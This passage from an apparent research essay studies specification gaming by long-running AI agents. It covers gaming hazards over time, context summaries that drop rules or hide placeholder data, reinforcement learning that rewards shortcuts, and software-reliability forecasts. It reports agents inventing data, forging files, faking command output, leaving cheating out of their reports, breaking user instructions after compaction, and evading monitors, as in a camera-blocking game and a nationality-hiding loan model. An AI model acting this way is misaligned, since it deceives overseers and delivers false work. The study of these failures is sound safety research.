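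The average hazard can also rise because easy runs finish sooner, leaving a larger share of hard ones. Suppose half of all runs are easy, finish after five hours and have a gaming hazard of 0.5% per hour. The other half are hard, last for days and have a hazard of 3% per hour. The average hazard would be about 1.75% per hour at first and 3% after the easy runs finished, even though the hazard within each run stayed constant. This is the reverse of the earlier example of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which the pooled hazard appeared to fall.

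### The same obstacle at hours 1, 10 and 100

An experiment could avoid most of these problems by giving agents the same obstacle at different times. The obstacle might be a small programming task with contradictory tests and a planted shortcut that software can detect. The task would be self-contained, so its difficulty wouldn't depend on the rest of the project. Some agents would meet it after one hour of routine work, others after ten hours or 100.

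Researchers would also need to vary the length of the context separately. An agent at hour 1 could receive a long history of unrelated work, and one at hour 100 could continue with only its instructions, its current files and its most recent actions. The histories should contain no gaming that the agent could copy. Including some neutral text of the same length, as Gamage did, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

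A model's parameters normally don't change during a run, so time can affect its behavior only through the information it gets from its context, its files and perhaps a clock. The table shows the rates of gaming that three explanations would predict at the earliest and latest obstacles, using 5% and 15% as illustrative values.

| Obstacle | Context | If only the obstacle matters | If long context raises the risk | If something else about long work raises the risk |
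|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Short | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Hour 1 | Long | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Hour 100 | Short | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Hour 100 | Long | 5% | 15% | 15% |

Today's evidence mostly compares something like the first row with the last, so it can't distinguish the last two explanations.

*ContextEcho* (2026) saves copies of a model's context at different points in long coding sessions and asks the model the same question from each copy. The study found changes in how assistants express themselves. After hours of debugging, for example, an assistant asked about its favourite programming language could give a noticeably different answer from its usual cautious one. Researchers could adapt this method to test for gaming by replacing the question with the obstacle and also copying the project's files.

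Researchers could copy each run at hours 1, 10 and 100 and give every copy the same obstacle. Each copy would meet the obstacle only once, so an agent couldn't learn from an earlier attempt. Using only runs that reach hour 100 would keep the same runs in all three groups, and giving every copy the same remaining time would remove the effect of an approaching deadline. Researchers would also have to restate the rules in full before the obstacle in half of the copies. If this removed a late rise in gaming, a likely cause of the rise would be that agents lose track of the rules over time.

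They could estimate both effects by adapting the regression from *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*:

log(q / (1 − q)) = α + β × log₁₀(hours) + γ × log₁₀(context length)

Here q is the chance of gaming at the obstacle. If β is positive, gaming becomes more likely with more hours of work, even at the same context length. If γ is positive, a longer context makes gaming more likely after the same number of hours.

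The results should record separately whether the agent gamed the specification, reported the contradiction, failed honestly or ran out of time. Bouke's audit suggests that few evaluations do this. Of 102 agent-safety evaluations, 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure, and only 26 treated stopping safely as a separate outcome.

The experiment would be expensive but possible. Detecting a rise in the gaming rate from 10% to 20% would take about 200 independent trials at each point. If each 100-hour run supplied one copy for each of the three points, that would mean 200 runs, or 20,000 hours of agent time. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 runs. Researchers could save money by starting several trials from each copy, but trials that share a history would add less information than trials from separate runs.

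## What context summaries and handoffs do to earlier shortcuts

A week of work produces far more text than a model can read at once. When an agent's history grows too long, its software replaces most of it with a summary, a process called compaction. A handoff passes the work to a new session or another agent through notes, files or a summary. In both cases, the agent that continues the work has only the summary or notes and the remaining files as a record of what was done earlier.

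### How often a long run compacts

Compaction usually starts when the history reaches a set number of tokens, often 90–95% of what the model can read at once. The software prompts the model to summarise what it has done, what remains and which instructions still apply, then replaces the history with the summary. At the next compaction, the model summarises that summary along with the newer work, so a detail missing from the first summary is unlikely to return.

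*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) counted compactions in long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding an existing program from scratch. Runs were capped at 6 or 10 hours, depending on the task. The weekly projections below assume that every run lasted 10 hours and that compactions would continue at the same rate.

| Model | Per run, compacting at 160,000 tokens | Projected per week | Per run, compacting at 380,000 tokens | Projected per week |
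|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 82 | 0.7 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 253 | 2.0 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 466 | 0.8 | 13 |

The weekly numbers of compactions would be higher if the runs were shorter than ten hours, and lower if the software let a model fill a million-token window before compacting. Fifty compactions in a week is well within this range.

### A placeholder on day one

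In a hypothetical example, a company gives an agent five days to forecast a city's electricity demand from ten years of meter readings and tells it not to use made-up data. On the first day, the agent finds that it can't decode the readings for 2019. The company's test checks only that every hour has a plausible value. The agent fills the gap with averages from other years, notes that these are placeholders, and passes the test. This is specification gaming, but the agent's history still contains both the rule and the note.

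That evening the history gets too long, and the agent summarises the day as "data cleaning done, all tests pass". It spends the next three days building and tuning a forecasting model on the data and comparing it with the company's old forecasts. When it writes a report on the fifth day, it no longer has any reason to suspect that a tenth of the data is invented.

The summary has caused three different problems:

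- The agent has lost the rule against made-up data, so it may fill the next gap in the same way.
- It has lost the record of its shortcut, so it treats a false result as sound.
- A manager who reads only the final summary can't see that anything is wrong.

Only losing the rule makes new gaming more likely. Losing the record of a shortcut causes no new gaming, because the later work is honest, but it lets more work build up on the false result. The manager's problem means that a company that checks only summaries will underestimate how often its agents game.

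Forgetting could occasionally help. If a summary omits the location of an answer file, the agent may not use that shortcut again.

### What happens when a summary drops a rule

Most research on compaction and safety is about lost rules. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary jobs in which they could take a forbidden action, such as rolling back a company's software without the required approval. Agents broke the rules in none of the 100 runs whose summaries kept them, and in 87 of the 100 runs whose summaries left them out. The researchers left the rules out deliberately and chose four kinds of job that had produced many violations before, so the result shows how dangerous a lost rule can be, but not how often summaries lose one.

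Chen had models write the summaries. Across seven models, the violation rate rose from 0% when the rule was in context to 30% after one compaction. In a test of repeated compaction, it reached 78% after four rounds. In 81 runs examined more closely, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary had kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary had dropped it.

Whether an agent broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the difference suggests that a handoff can make a careful agent unreliable.

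Chen tested harsh conditions, forcing the models to write very short summaries. Violations fell from 28% to 7% when the summary limit rose from 15 words to 300. After compaction, a user directly asked for the forbidden action, for example emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. Such requests are harmless unless a company bans them, and agents with no rule complied 47% of the time. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but it raised violations involving actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a secret key, by only 6. The effect on a ban on cheating may fall somewhere between the two.

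*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more everyday case. A user asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

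### Lost rules in realistic work

Salle and colleagues looked for the same problem in longer, more realistic tasks. Agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, deriving their version from it, or using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the software had prompted the model to keep lasting constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

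A company would probably not notice from its agents' scores that summaries had dropped some of its rules. Compacting context earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues explain that agents can recover most of what they need by rereading their own files, but the rules are usually not in those files. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requests for features but 37% of their instructions about what not to do or touch, a category that would include bans on shortcuts.

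But agents weren't clearly more likely to break a rule after a summary dropped it. Between one compaction and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped (23 of 3,940) and 0.3% of those it had kept (3 of 1,040). This difference could easily be due to chance. If we treat the cases as independent, the odds of breaking a dropped rule could be anywhere from 40% lower to almost seven times as high as for a kept one. The result from real coding sessions was similar. Agents violated 29% of dropped constraints (7 of 24) and 19% of kept ones (26 of 137).

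Claude Opus 4.6 began cheating before the first compaction in 10 of the 12 runs where it cheated, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in only one of their combined 21. The paper's main text states that cheating began before the first compaction, which would rule out lost rules as the cause, but this is true only of Claude Opus 4.6. In 15 of the 21 GPT runs, the cheating followed a summary that had dropped the relevant rule. This could be a coincidence, because both GPT models dropped most rules at almost every compaction.

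These results are compatible with the much higher rates in the other experiments. Chen and Ying and colleagues gave the agent a tempting opportunity to take a forbidden action soon after the rule disappeared, whereas an agent rebuilding a program may go through many compactions without any reason to break a rule. If obstacles cause gaming, a lost rule should matter mainly when the agent meets an obstacle.

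### Small losses over fifty compactions

Even a low rate of loss becomes serious when it repeats. If each compaction has a 2% chance of dropping a rule, and nothing restores it, then over 50 compactions

chance of losing the rule = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Because the rule usually disappears partway through, about 38% of the summaries would lack it. Keeping the chance of losing the rule to 1% over the whole week would require a loss rate of about 1 in 5,000 per compaction.

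How much losing a rule increases gaming depends on how much the rule had been restraining the agent. Suppose, with hypothetical rates, that an agent meets an obstacle every six hours and games 1% of them with a ban in its context and 5% without one. Its chance of gaming at least once in a week is 25% if the ban is always in context and 76% if it never is. If each of 50 compactions has a 2% chance of dropping the ban, the weekly chance is about 46%.

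Real losses don't follow the formula exactly. In the program-rebuilding task, the first summary lacked 31% of the rules. If each later summary had dropped 31% of the remaining rules, 97% would have been gone by the tenth, but only 64% were. Some models probably keep rules far more reliably than others, just as some game far less often, so using the average loss at the first compaction would overestimate how many runs end up without a rule.

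### When later work relies on a false result

None of these experiments tested whether an agent forgets that it took a shortcut. The closest evidence is about ordinary failures. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 35 failed runs in which agents did tasks with everyday apps. Language models traced each failure to the action that caused it. In 29 runs, that action carried out an item in a summary. Of those 29 items, 22 had no support in what the agent had observed, and another three contradicted it.

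Most of these summaries had changed the meaning of the user's request or added a task nobody had asked for. Six are closer to the electricity forecast because they carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete. Min and Chen point out that after compaction the agent can't tell an established fact from a guess made while writing the summary. The study measured failures of any kind, so we can't tell from it how often this happens to the results of gaming.

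*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives some reason to expect summaries to lose this sort of information. It argues that summaries discard precise values and exceptions before they discard general statements. If the full record is "data cleaning done, except that 2019 is a placeholder", the exception is likely to disappear first.

Whether a summary treats a question as settled can also change what the agent does next. In one case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), the agent needed an article with seven authors, and every summary recorded that a candidate had eight. The summaries differed only in whether they treated this as ruling the article out. Eight summaries left the question open, and agents continuing from them kept needlessly rechecking the article they had already rejected. Three succeeded after 22 to 36 actions, and the other five used up all 39. A summary that wrongly records something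 as done could plausibly have the opposite effect and lead an agent to skip a check it needed.

An agent's files offer some protection. If the agent had written "placeholder" beside the invented readings, it might have noticed they were invented when it opened the file on the third day. Without that label, they would have looked genuine.

A reviewer who reads only the summary has less information than the agent, which can reopen its files. The summary is also an unreliable way to detect gaming, because models in AISI's tests often didn't mention their cheating when describing what they had done.

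Researchers could test both problems by planting a placeholder in a project. Some agents would continue from the full history, others from a summary that mentions the placeholder, and the rest from a summary that marks the step as done. They would count how many agents replaced the placeholder, and how many reviewers found it from the final summary, the files or the full log. About 40 runs in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of agents that replaced it.

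### Keeping rules outside the summary

The best-tested remedy is the one for lost rules. Chen stored the rules separately and had the software reinsert them word for word after every compaction. Violations fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models, and the rules took up only about 47 tokens. Agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so they hadn't just become more reluctant to act. Putting a rule in the system message, a set of standing instructions that many programs never summarise, worked equally well.

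Users often give instructions in passing, so these have to be recognised as rules before they can be preserved. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add any constraints to a running list. The list kept more than 90% of them, while ordinary summaries kept an average of 17%. The researchers then asked models to choose between an action that followed a constraint and one that broke it. Models chose correctly 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, where guessing would have scored 50%.

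Reinsertion also stops losses from building up. Suppose the software restores a rule from the original text after each compaction but fails 2% of the time. Over 50 compactions, 64% of runs would still have at least one lapse. But each lapse would last only until the next compaction, so the rule would be missing 2% of the time on average, compared with 38% if losses were permanent.

An agent can still break a rule that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In one of the sessions without the repeated instruction, the summary had changed the user's request for suggestions into a task to delete emails, and restating a rule doesn't correct that kind of error. A list of rules also doesn't record past shortcuts. A company could have agents keep a separate list of placeholders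 and unchecked results, and reinsert it after compaction too. That would probably help more with forgotten placeholders than with shortcuts that an agent never reported.

### Checking summaries against the full record

Another approach is to correct the summary. Min and Chen had a second model look for the source of each item in a summary, in either the results of the agent's actions or the previous summary. Their software then deleted every item for which the model found no source. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2 to 9 percentage points across four settings. In the setting with the largest gain, it rose from 64% to 73%, compared with 79% for agents that kept their full history.

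This method could fail badly on the electricity forecast, because having a source doesn't make an item true. It would keep "All tests pass", since the tests did pass. It might drop the note about the placeholders, because that note came from the agent's reasoning and not from the result of an action. Once "data cleaning done" appeared in one summary, it would count as a source for the next. In the study, items with a source were correct about as often as items without one (92% and 91%).

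*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks a summary against what the agent does next. The agent keeps working with its full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did in the meantime, and the software corrects the summary if it lacks something the agent has just used. This can catch errors such as when a summary turned an instruction to remove a function from one file into an instruction to remove it everywhere. Accuracy on coding and web research rose by up to 8.8 percentage points.

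The check covers only the few steps that the agent takes while the other model is writing. In coding tasks, 88% of summary errors first showed up within three steps, so a short window caught most of them. The check would probably miss a placeholder from the first day that matters only on the fourth.

An append-only log, where an agent can add entries but not change or delete them, would preserve everything. In the closest test, Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The test measured only performance, so a log might still help people find gaming. The log would have to be outside the agent's control, since agents in the Hugging Face incident faked the results of some of their commands.

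A reviewer could use such a log without reading the whole week of entries, by looking up the work behind each item that the final summary marks as done. In the electricity forecast, looking up "data cleaning done" would lead to the first day's entries, where the agent had noted that the 2019 readings were placeholders.

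## Whether long tasks teach agents to game or punish them for it

If the electricity forecast were part of the model's training, passing the test with invented meter readings would count as a success, and the model would become more likely to invent data again. But the city's actual demand might later show that the forecast was poor, and the developer could use that result to discourage the shortcut. Whether a long task teaches gaming or punishes it depends on which of these results the developer uses in training.

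### One reward for a whole run

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and making the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is an episode, which for an agent is the same as a run. If the only score R comes at the end, the simplest version of the update is

change to the model ∝ (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the change to the model that makes this action more likely. The baseline b is a reference score, such as the average. If a run scores above the baseline, training makes every action in it more likely, including dead ends and shortcuts.

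The effect of a shortcut shows up only over many runs. Agents open files in both high-scoring and low-scoring runs, so training raises and lowers the likelihood of that action by roughly equal amounts. But a shortcut that occurs mostly in high-scoring runs keeps becoming more likely.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, describe a recent recipe of this kind. T1 is an agent from Tencent that works on a command line and can make more than 300 tool calls per task. After each run, hidden tests check the result, and the score is the number of checks passed divided by 20. A second model, the critic, predicts the final score from the run so far. With the settings that Yang and colleagues chose, the credit for each action works out as

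credit = final score − critic's prediction just before the action

Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 throughout 200 steps of honest work, and a shortcut at step 201 raises the final score to 0.8. All 201 actions then get a credit of 0.6. If the critic's prediction rises after the shortcut, later actions get less credit, but the shortcut still gets as much as the honest work before it. GRPO, a common method without a critic, gives every token in the run the same credit.

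The main defence against gaming in T1's training was to filter the tasks. A language model audited them and rejected those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution, or tests too weak to confirm that the agent had reached the goal. One pass accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline. The researchers then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. Rewriting instructions can remove hidden requirements but can't strengthen weak tests. T1's success rate on one benchmark rose from 49.4% to 64.0% during reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from this whether it games more or less than before.

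The reward also affected how long T1 worked. In earlier experiments with a smaller model, runs grew uncontrollably as the agent kept working to pass more tests. In the main training, the average run rose from about 10 tool calls to 21 and then levelled off. To save time, the software started more runs than it needed and cancelled the slowest (48 of 561 in one measured step). The slowest runs were therefore the most likely to be left out of training, and the model lost anything it might have learned from them about gaming or honesty.

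### Why longer episodes leave more room for shortcuts

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer tasks are harder to oversee because agents have more choices, reach situations that people know less well, and have time to tamper with the tools used to check them. Some shortcuts also take several steps, none of which benefits the agent on its own. For example, an agent might write weak tests on Monday and then write code on Wednesday that passes them, and a reviewer who looked at each step separately might find nothing wrong.

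A fixed amount of reviewing also covers a smaller share of a longer run. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen steps has a 50% chance of seeing any particular step in a run of 200 steps and a 1% chance in a run of 10,000.

There is another reason, which applies even if the checks don't get worse. If a run scores 1 when it passes and 0 otherwise, reinforcement learning favours a shortcut over honest work when

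chance that the check accepts the shortcut > chance that honest work succeeds

Under Ord's half-life model, an agent that completes half of its tasks at one length completes only about 6% of tasks four times as long. A shortcut that passes the check 10% of the time would therefore succeed less often than honest work on the shorter tasks, but more often on the longer ones. Developers who train agents on tasks the agents can rarely complete honestly need checks that almost never accept a shortcut.

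A penalty for getting caught would help. If a caught shortcut scored −1 instead of 0, and honest work succeeded 10% of the time, the shortcut would have to pass the check more than 55% of the time to be worthwhile. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that a capable agent trained against a monitor might learn to evade the monitor instead of giving up the behaviour.

### Models before and after reinforcement learning

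The largest measured difference is between two DeepSeek models. Thaman found gaming in 0.6% of runs by DeepSeek-V3 (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10.0–18.5%), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The models share an architecture and initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning.

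Their success rates were 77.8% and 81.2%, which suggests that R1-Zero's higher rate of gaming wasn't just the result of being much more capable. But the two models differ in everything that happened after the initial training, and Thaman doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also had a higher rate in each of the four kinds of work. Some of V3's rates for these, such as 0.4%, seem too low for the number of runs, since a single event in about 70 runs would be 1.4%. The overall comparison is more reliable than this breakdown.

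*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of models before and after training that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was for an OLMo model that had already learned from examples written by reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Averaged across the pairs, the rate roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43% on others. Much of the reinforcement learning used maths and coding problems, so models may have carried habits from training into similar tasks.

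Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks before reasoning training to have a chance to game them. The size of the effect also depends on the training and the test. DeepSeek-R1, which is closely related to R1-Zero, gamed only 56% more than V3 in this study, whereas Thaman found a 23-fold difference for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to frequent gaming. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included it, and Thaman found no gaming by that model on his standard tasks.

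None of these comparisons varies the length of training episodes while keeping everything else the same. They support the claim that reinforcement learning can increase gaming, but not that longer episodes increase it further. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same checks and shortcuts, ending the episode after every stage for one copy and after every ten stages for the other. They would then compare how often each copy gamed new tasks.

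### Rewards that reach only one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), prevents an action from getting credit for what happens later. The two kinds of credit for an action at step t, ignoring any discount for delay, are

ordinary reinforcement learning: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward and approvalₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through plans that make sense to the overseer in advance.

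In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write simple tests that bad code could pass. Another training method, MONA, gave the test-writing step no credit for the code passing later, so the model had no incentive to make its tests easy. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher during training than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

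The experiment that came closest to varying task length used a simple grid game. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game when it sees the first box go in, but the agent can block its view with another box and then push in both. Blocking the camera loses a fraction of a point at first and gains points only later. Agents learned to do it when training credited actions for rewards far enough ahead, but not when that credit reached only one step ahead.

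When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, credit for later rewards had to reach further back before the agent could do the task. Even with very inaccurate judgements, the agent did the task without gaming it at some range of distances. This is good evidence that letting credit reach further can cause gaming. But the researchers tested this only in a small game, and they varied how far credit reached, not the length of the episode.

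Heath (2026) returned to this game in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and reported gaming in 91.5% of runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and none with MONA. These figures come from the original team's released data, so they aren't an independent replication.

Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal overseer with models that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or gaming. The best agent trained this way never gamed, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original, so a lack of training may explain its poor performance. An agent that seldom achieves anything has fewer chances to game, so the absence of gaming is only weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

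MONA can't prevent a shortcut that earns reward immediately. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge work in the largest pieces they can evaluate accurately. A week-long run might contain hundreds of such pieces, which would make training expensive. MONA also stops an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognise in advance, and the researchers don't recommend it for today's systems.

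### When later work exposes a shortcut

Longer tasks have so far seemed to favour gaming, but they may also expose it, because the agent may also have to build on its own results, whereas on a short task it only has to get past the grader. Thaman describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a statistical model. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. If the agent had then needed to make predictions with that model, it would have failed.

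People and running systems can expose shortcuts too. A company notices when its payment service rejects real customers, and a chemist notices when a predicted reaction doesn't happen. An agent that expects to face these consequences has a reason to do the work properly.

As a rough illustration, suppose a week-long run has 28 stages, and each later stage has a 10% chance of exposing an earlier shortcut, which the agent then repairs. A shortcut in the first stage survives to the end only about 6% of the time. If the agent takes a shortcut in 1% of stages, we would expect 0.095 surviving shortcuts per run, compared with 0.28 if none were repaired. Doubling the run to two weeks would raise this only to 0.10, because the second week would expose about 95% of the shortcuts left over from the first. Under these assumptions, the finished work from a very long run would be hardly more likely to contain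 a shortcut than work from a moderately long one, although the agent would take twice as many shortcuts in two weeks as in one.

But later work exposes a shortcut only if the false part makes that work fail. The averages used in place of the 2019 meter readings would cause no error in any later step of the forecast. An agent can also cover one false result with another. In Thaman's chains, the most common exploit was to skip required work, for example by forging the files that the next step needed. His grader caught these forgeries, but in a project without such a check, they might have carried through to later steps.

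SWE-Marathon provides little evidence that long projects by themselves lead agents to remove their shortcuts. Of the 179 runs with attempted gaming, 132 (74%) still had a shortcut in the submitted work. The rate depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 52 of its 57 runs with an attempt, while Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 together did so in 2 of 19. All three models worked on the same projects, so dependencies between steps can't explain most of this difference. The Claude models may have been more willing to abandon a shortcut, or their attempts may have been milder, such as looking at a solution file.

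### 132 shortcuts that earned nothing

None of those 132 shipped shortcuts earned a reward, yet agents kept taking them. This isn't surprising, because Desai and colleagues ran their checks after each agent had submitted its work, so the agent never learned that its shortcut had failed. The next run started without any memory of the last one, and the benchmark wasn't training the models.

A shortcut can fail without making the agent less likely to try it. The result can change behaviour within a run only if it reaches the agent while it is still working, and in later runs only if it enters the model's training or a memory that those runs can read. In SWE-Marathon, the results mainly reached the benchmark's designers, who had closed 12 exploits before release.

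Even if training had used the rewards, a score of zero might not have discouraged gaming much. Agents failed most of their tasks, and on the hardest ones honest work would usually have scored zero too. If the critic predicts a score of 0.02, a caught shortcut gets a credit of −0.02. An accepted shortcut would get +0.98, enough to offset 49 caught ones.

Whether training discourages shortcuts also depends on how the developer scores the runs it catches. Desai and colleagues set the final reward to zero whenever an anti-cheating check caught an agent, but they note that such runs could still score highly on the other tests. A training process that gave credit for each test passed, as T1's did, could have rewarded some of the same shortcuts unless it also zeroed the whole score when an agent was caught.

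Shortcuts also used only 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs. The designers had wanted obvious shortcuts to take at least as much effort as honest work. They may still have achieved this for shortcuts that succeed, since no agent found one.

Low cost makes even an unlikely shortcut attractive to an agent or company that cares about reward per token. The shortcut then pays when

chance of acceptance > chance of honest success × relative cost

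If honest work succeeds 10% of the time, a shortcut that uses 0.05 times as many tokens needs only a 0.5% chance of acceptance to match its success rate per token, and one that uses 0.45 times as many needs 4.5%. All 132 shortcuts failed, but the true chance of acceptance could still be as high as 2.2%. The benchmark's defences therefore made gaming a poor strategy per attempt on tasks with a 10% success rate, but the shortcuts that used the fewest tokens may not have been a poor strategy per token. The 2.2% could also be too low, because it leaves out any shortcut that both the grader and the later audit missed.

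### Sales quotas and customer ratings

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* includes two simulations that cast doubt on the idea that business results are harder to game than tests. In the first, an agent has to record sales on the last day of the quarter, but the valid sales aren't enough to meet its quota. Its emails include ways to make up the difference, such as claiming a colleague's sale or recording one with too large a discount. Agents gamed this setting more often than most of the others, but almost never did so when the instructions banned these practices.

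The quota failed as a safeguard because the agent recorded the sales itself and the software only added them up. A real company might discover an invalid sale when the customer disputes the bill, but by then the quarter would be over and the agent would have met its target.

In the second simulation, an agent answers questions from friendly and hostile customers and is supposed to send each one a link to rate its work. The researchers counted it as gaming if the agent left out the link more often for hostile customers. The average rating would then be misleading even if every rating were honest, because the agent influenced who gave one.

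These tests used simulated customers and short tasks, so they don't show how an agent would behave if it ran a business for months and had to deal with complaints, refunds and lost customers.

### Which outcomes discourage gaming

An outcome discourages gaming when it arrives in time to affect the current run or the training that follows, and when a person or software can trace it to the shortcut. It also shouldn't be easier for the agent to influence the outcome directly than to improve its work.

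| Outcome | Prompt? | Attributable? | Hard to influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next step can't open an empty model file | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent can't forge the next result |
| A sales total that the agent records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ratings from customers the agent selects | Yes | Partly | No |
| Tomorrow's electricity demand | Within a day | Rarely | Yes |
| A program that fails after months of use | No | Sometimes | Usually |

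It can be hard to trace an outcome to a shortcut, even when the outcome arrives promptly and is measured accurately. Suppose the invented meter readings raise the electricity forecast's average error from 4.0% to 4.1%, while the weather and other factors move the weekly error up or down by about one percentage point. Even with a reliable baseline of 4.0%, a company would need about 780 weeks, or 15 years, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the invented data doubled the error to 8%, the company would probably notice in the first week.

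Feedback on outcomes also doesn't penalize an agent for reaching a good result by a forbidden route. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality, and then decide from the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, which let it use the forbidden information without triggering a monitor. This made its decisions more accurate, so feedback on accuracy rewarded the violation.

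MONA prevented this when the reward for the rewritten application didn't depend on the final decision. The gaming returned when the researchers judged each rewrite by having a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan. They therefore argue that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good in advance, not on its results. For sycophancy, they cite an opposite proposal by Liang and colleagues, who would show reviewers a simulation of what happens after a user follows the model's advice. That could expose flattering advice that looks good at first but causes harm. Developers can use outcomes in this way to find false results, but they still need a separate check of how the agent reached them.

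## What software reliability models can show about gaming

A developer who catches an agent gaming its task will usually close the shortcut and let the agent continue. Engineers have long debugged ordinary software in the same way, running a program until it fails, repairing the fault, and running it again. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to forecast how many more will occur. Each instance of gaming would count as a failure, and the fault would be whatever made it possible, such as an answer file the agent can read or a habit it learned in training.

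### Three forecasting curves

One of the first such models, by Jelinski and Moranda, dates from 1972. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), it assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults N, each with the same constant hazard φ. Every repair removes one fault immediately and adds none. After i repairs,

failure rate = φ × (N − i)

Each repair therefore lowers the rate by the same amount. With ten faults and a φ of 1% per run, the rate starts at 10%, drops to 9% after one repair, and reaches zero after ten.

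The Goel–Okumoto model (1979) produces a similar curve but treats the number of failures as random:

expected failures by time t = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the number of failures that would ever occur, and b sets how quickly they are detected. The curve rises steeply at first and then levels off at a.

The Musa–Okumoto model (1984) has no such ceiling:

expected failures by time t = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt)

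Here λ₀ is the starting failure rate, and θ sets how fast the rate falls as failures accumulate. Failures become rarer but never stop. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) explains that models of this type assume fault-free software is impossible, because repairs can introduce new faults.

Later repairs should help less than earlier ones because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so engineers repair them first. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the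 faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

### Forecasts from an invented series

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 week-long runs and fixes the cause of each gaming event. The counts below are invented. I fitted both curves by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the counts most probable.

| Runs | Invented events | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
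| 1–25 | 16 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| 26–50 | 8 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| 51–75 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 76–100 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 101–125 | Forecast | 1.6 | 2.9 |
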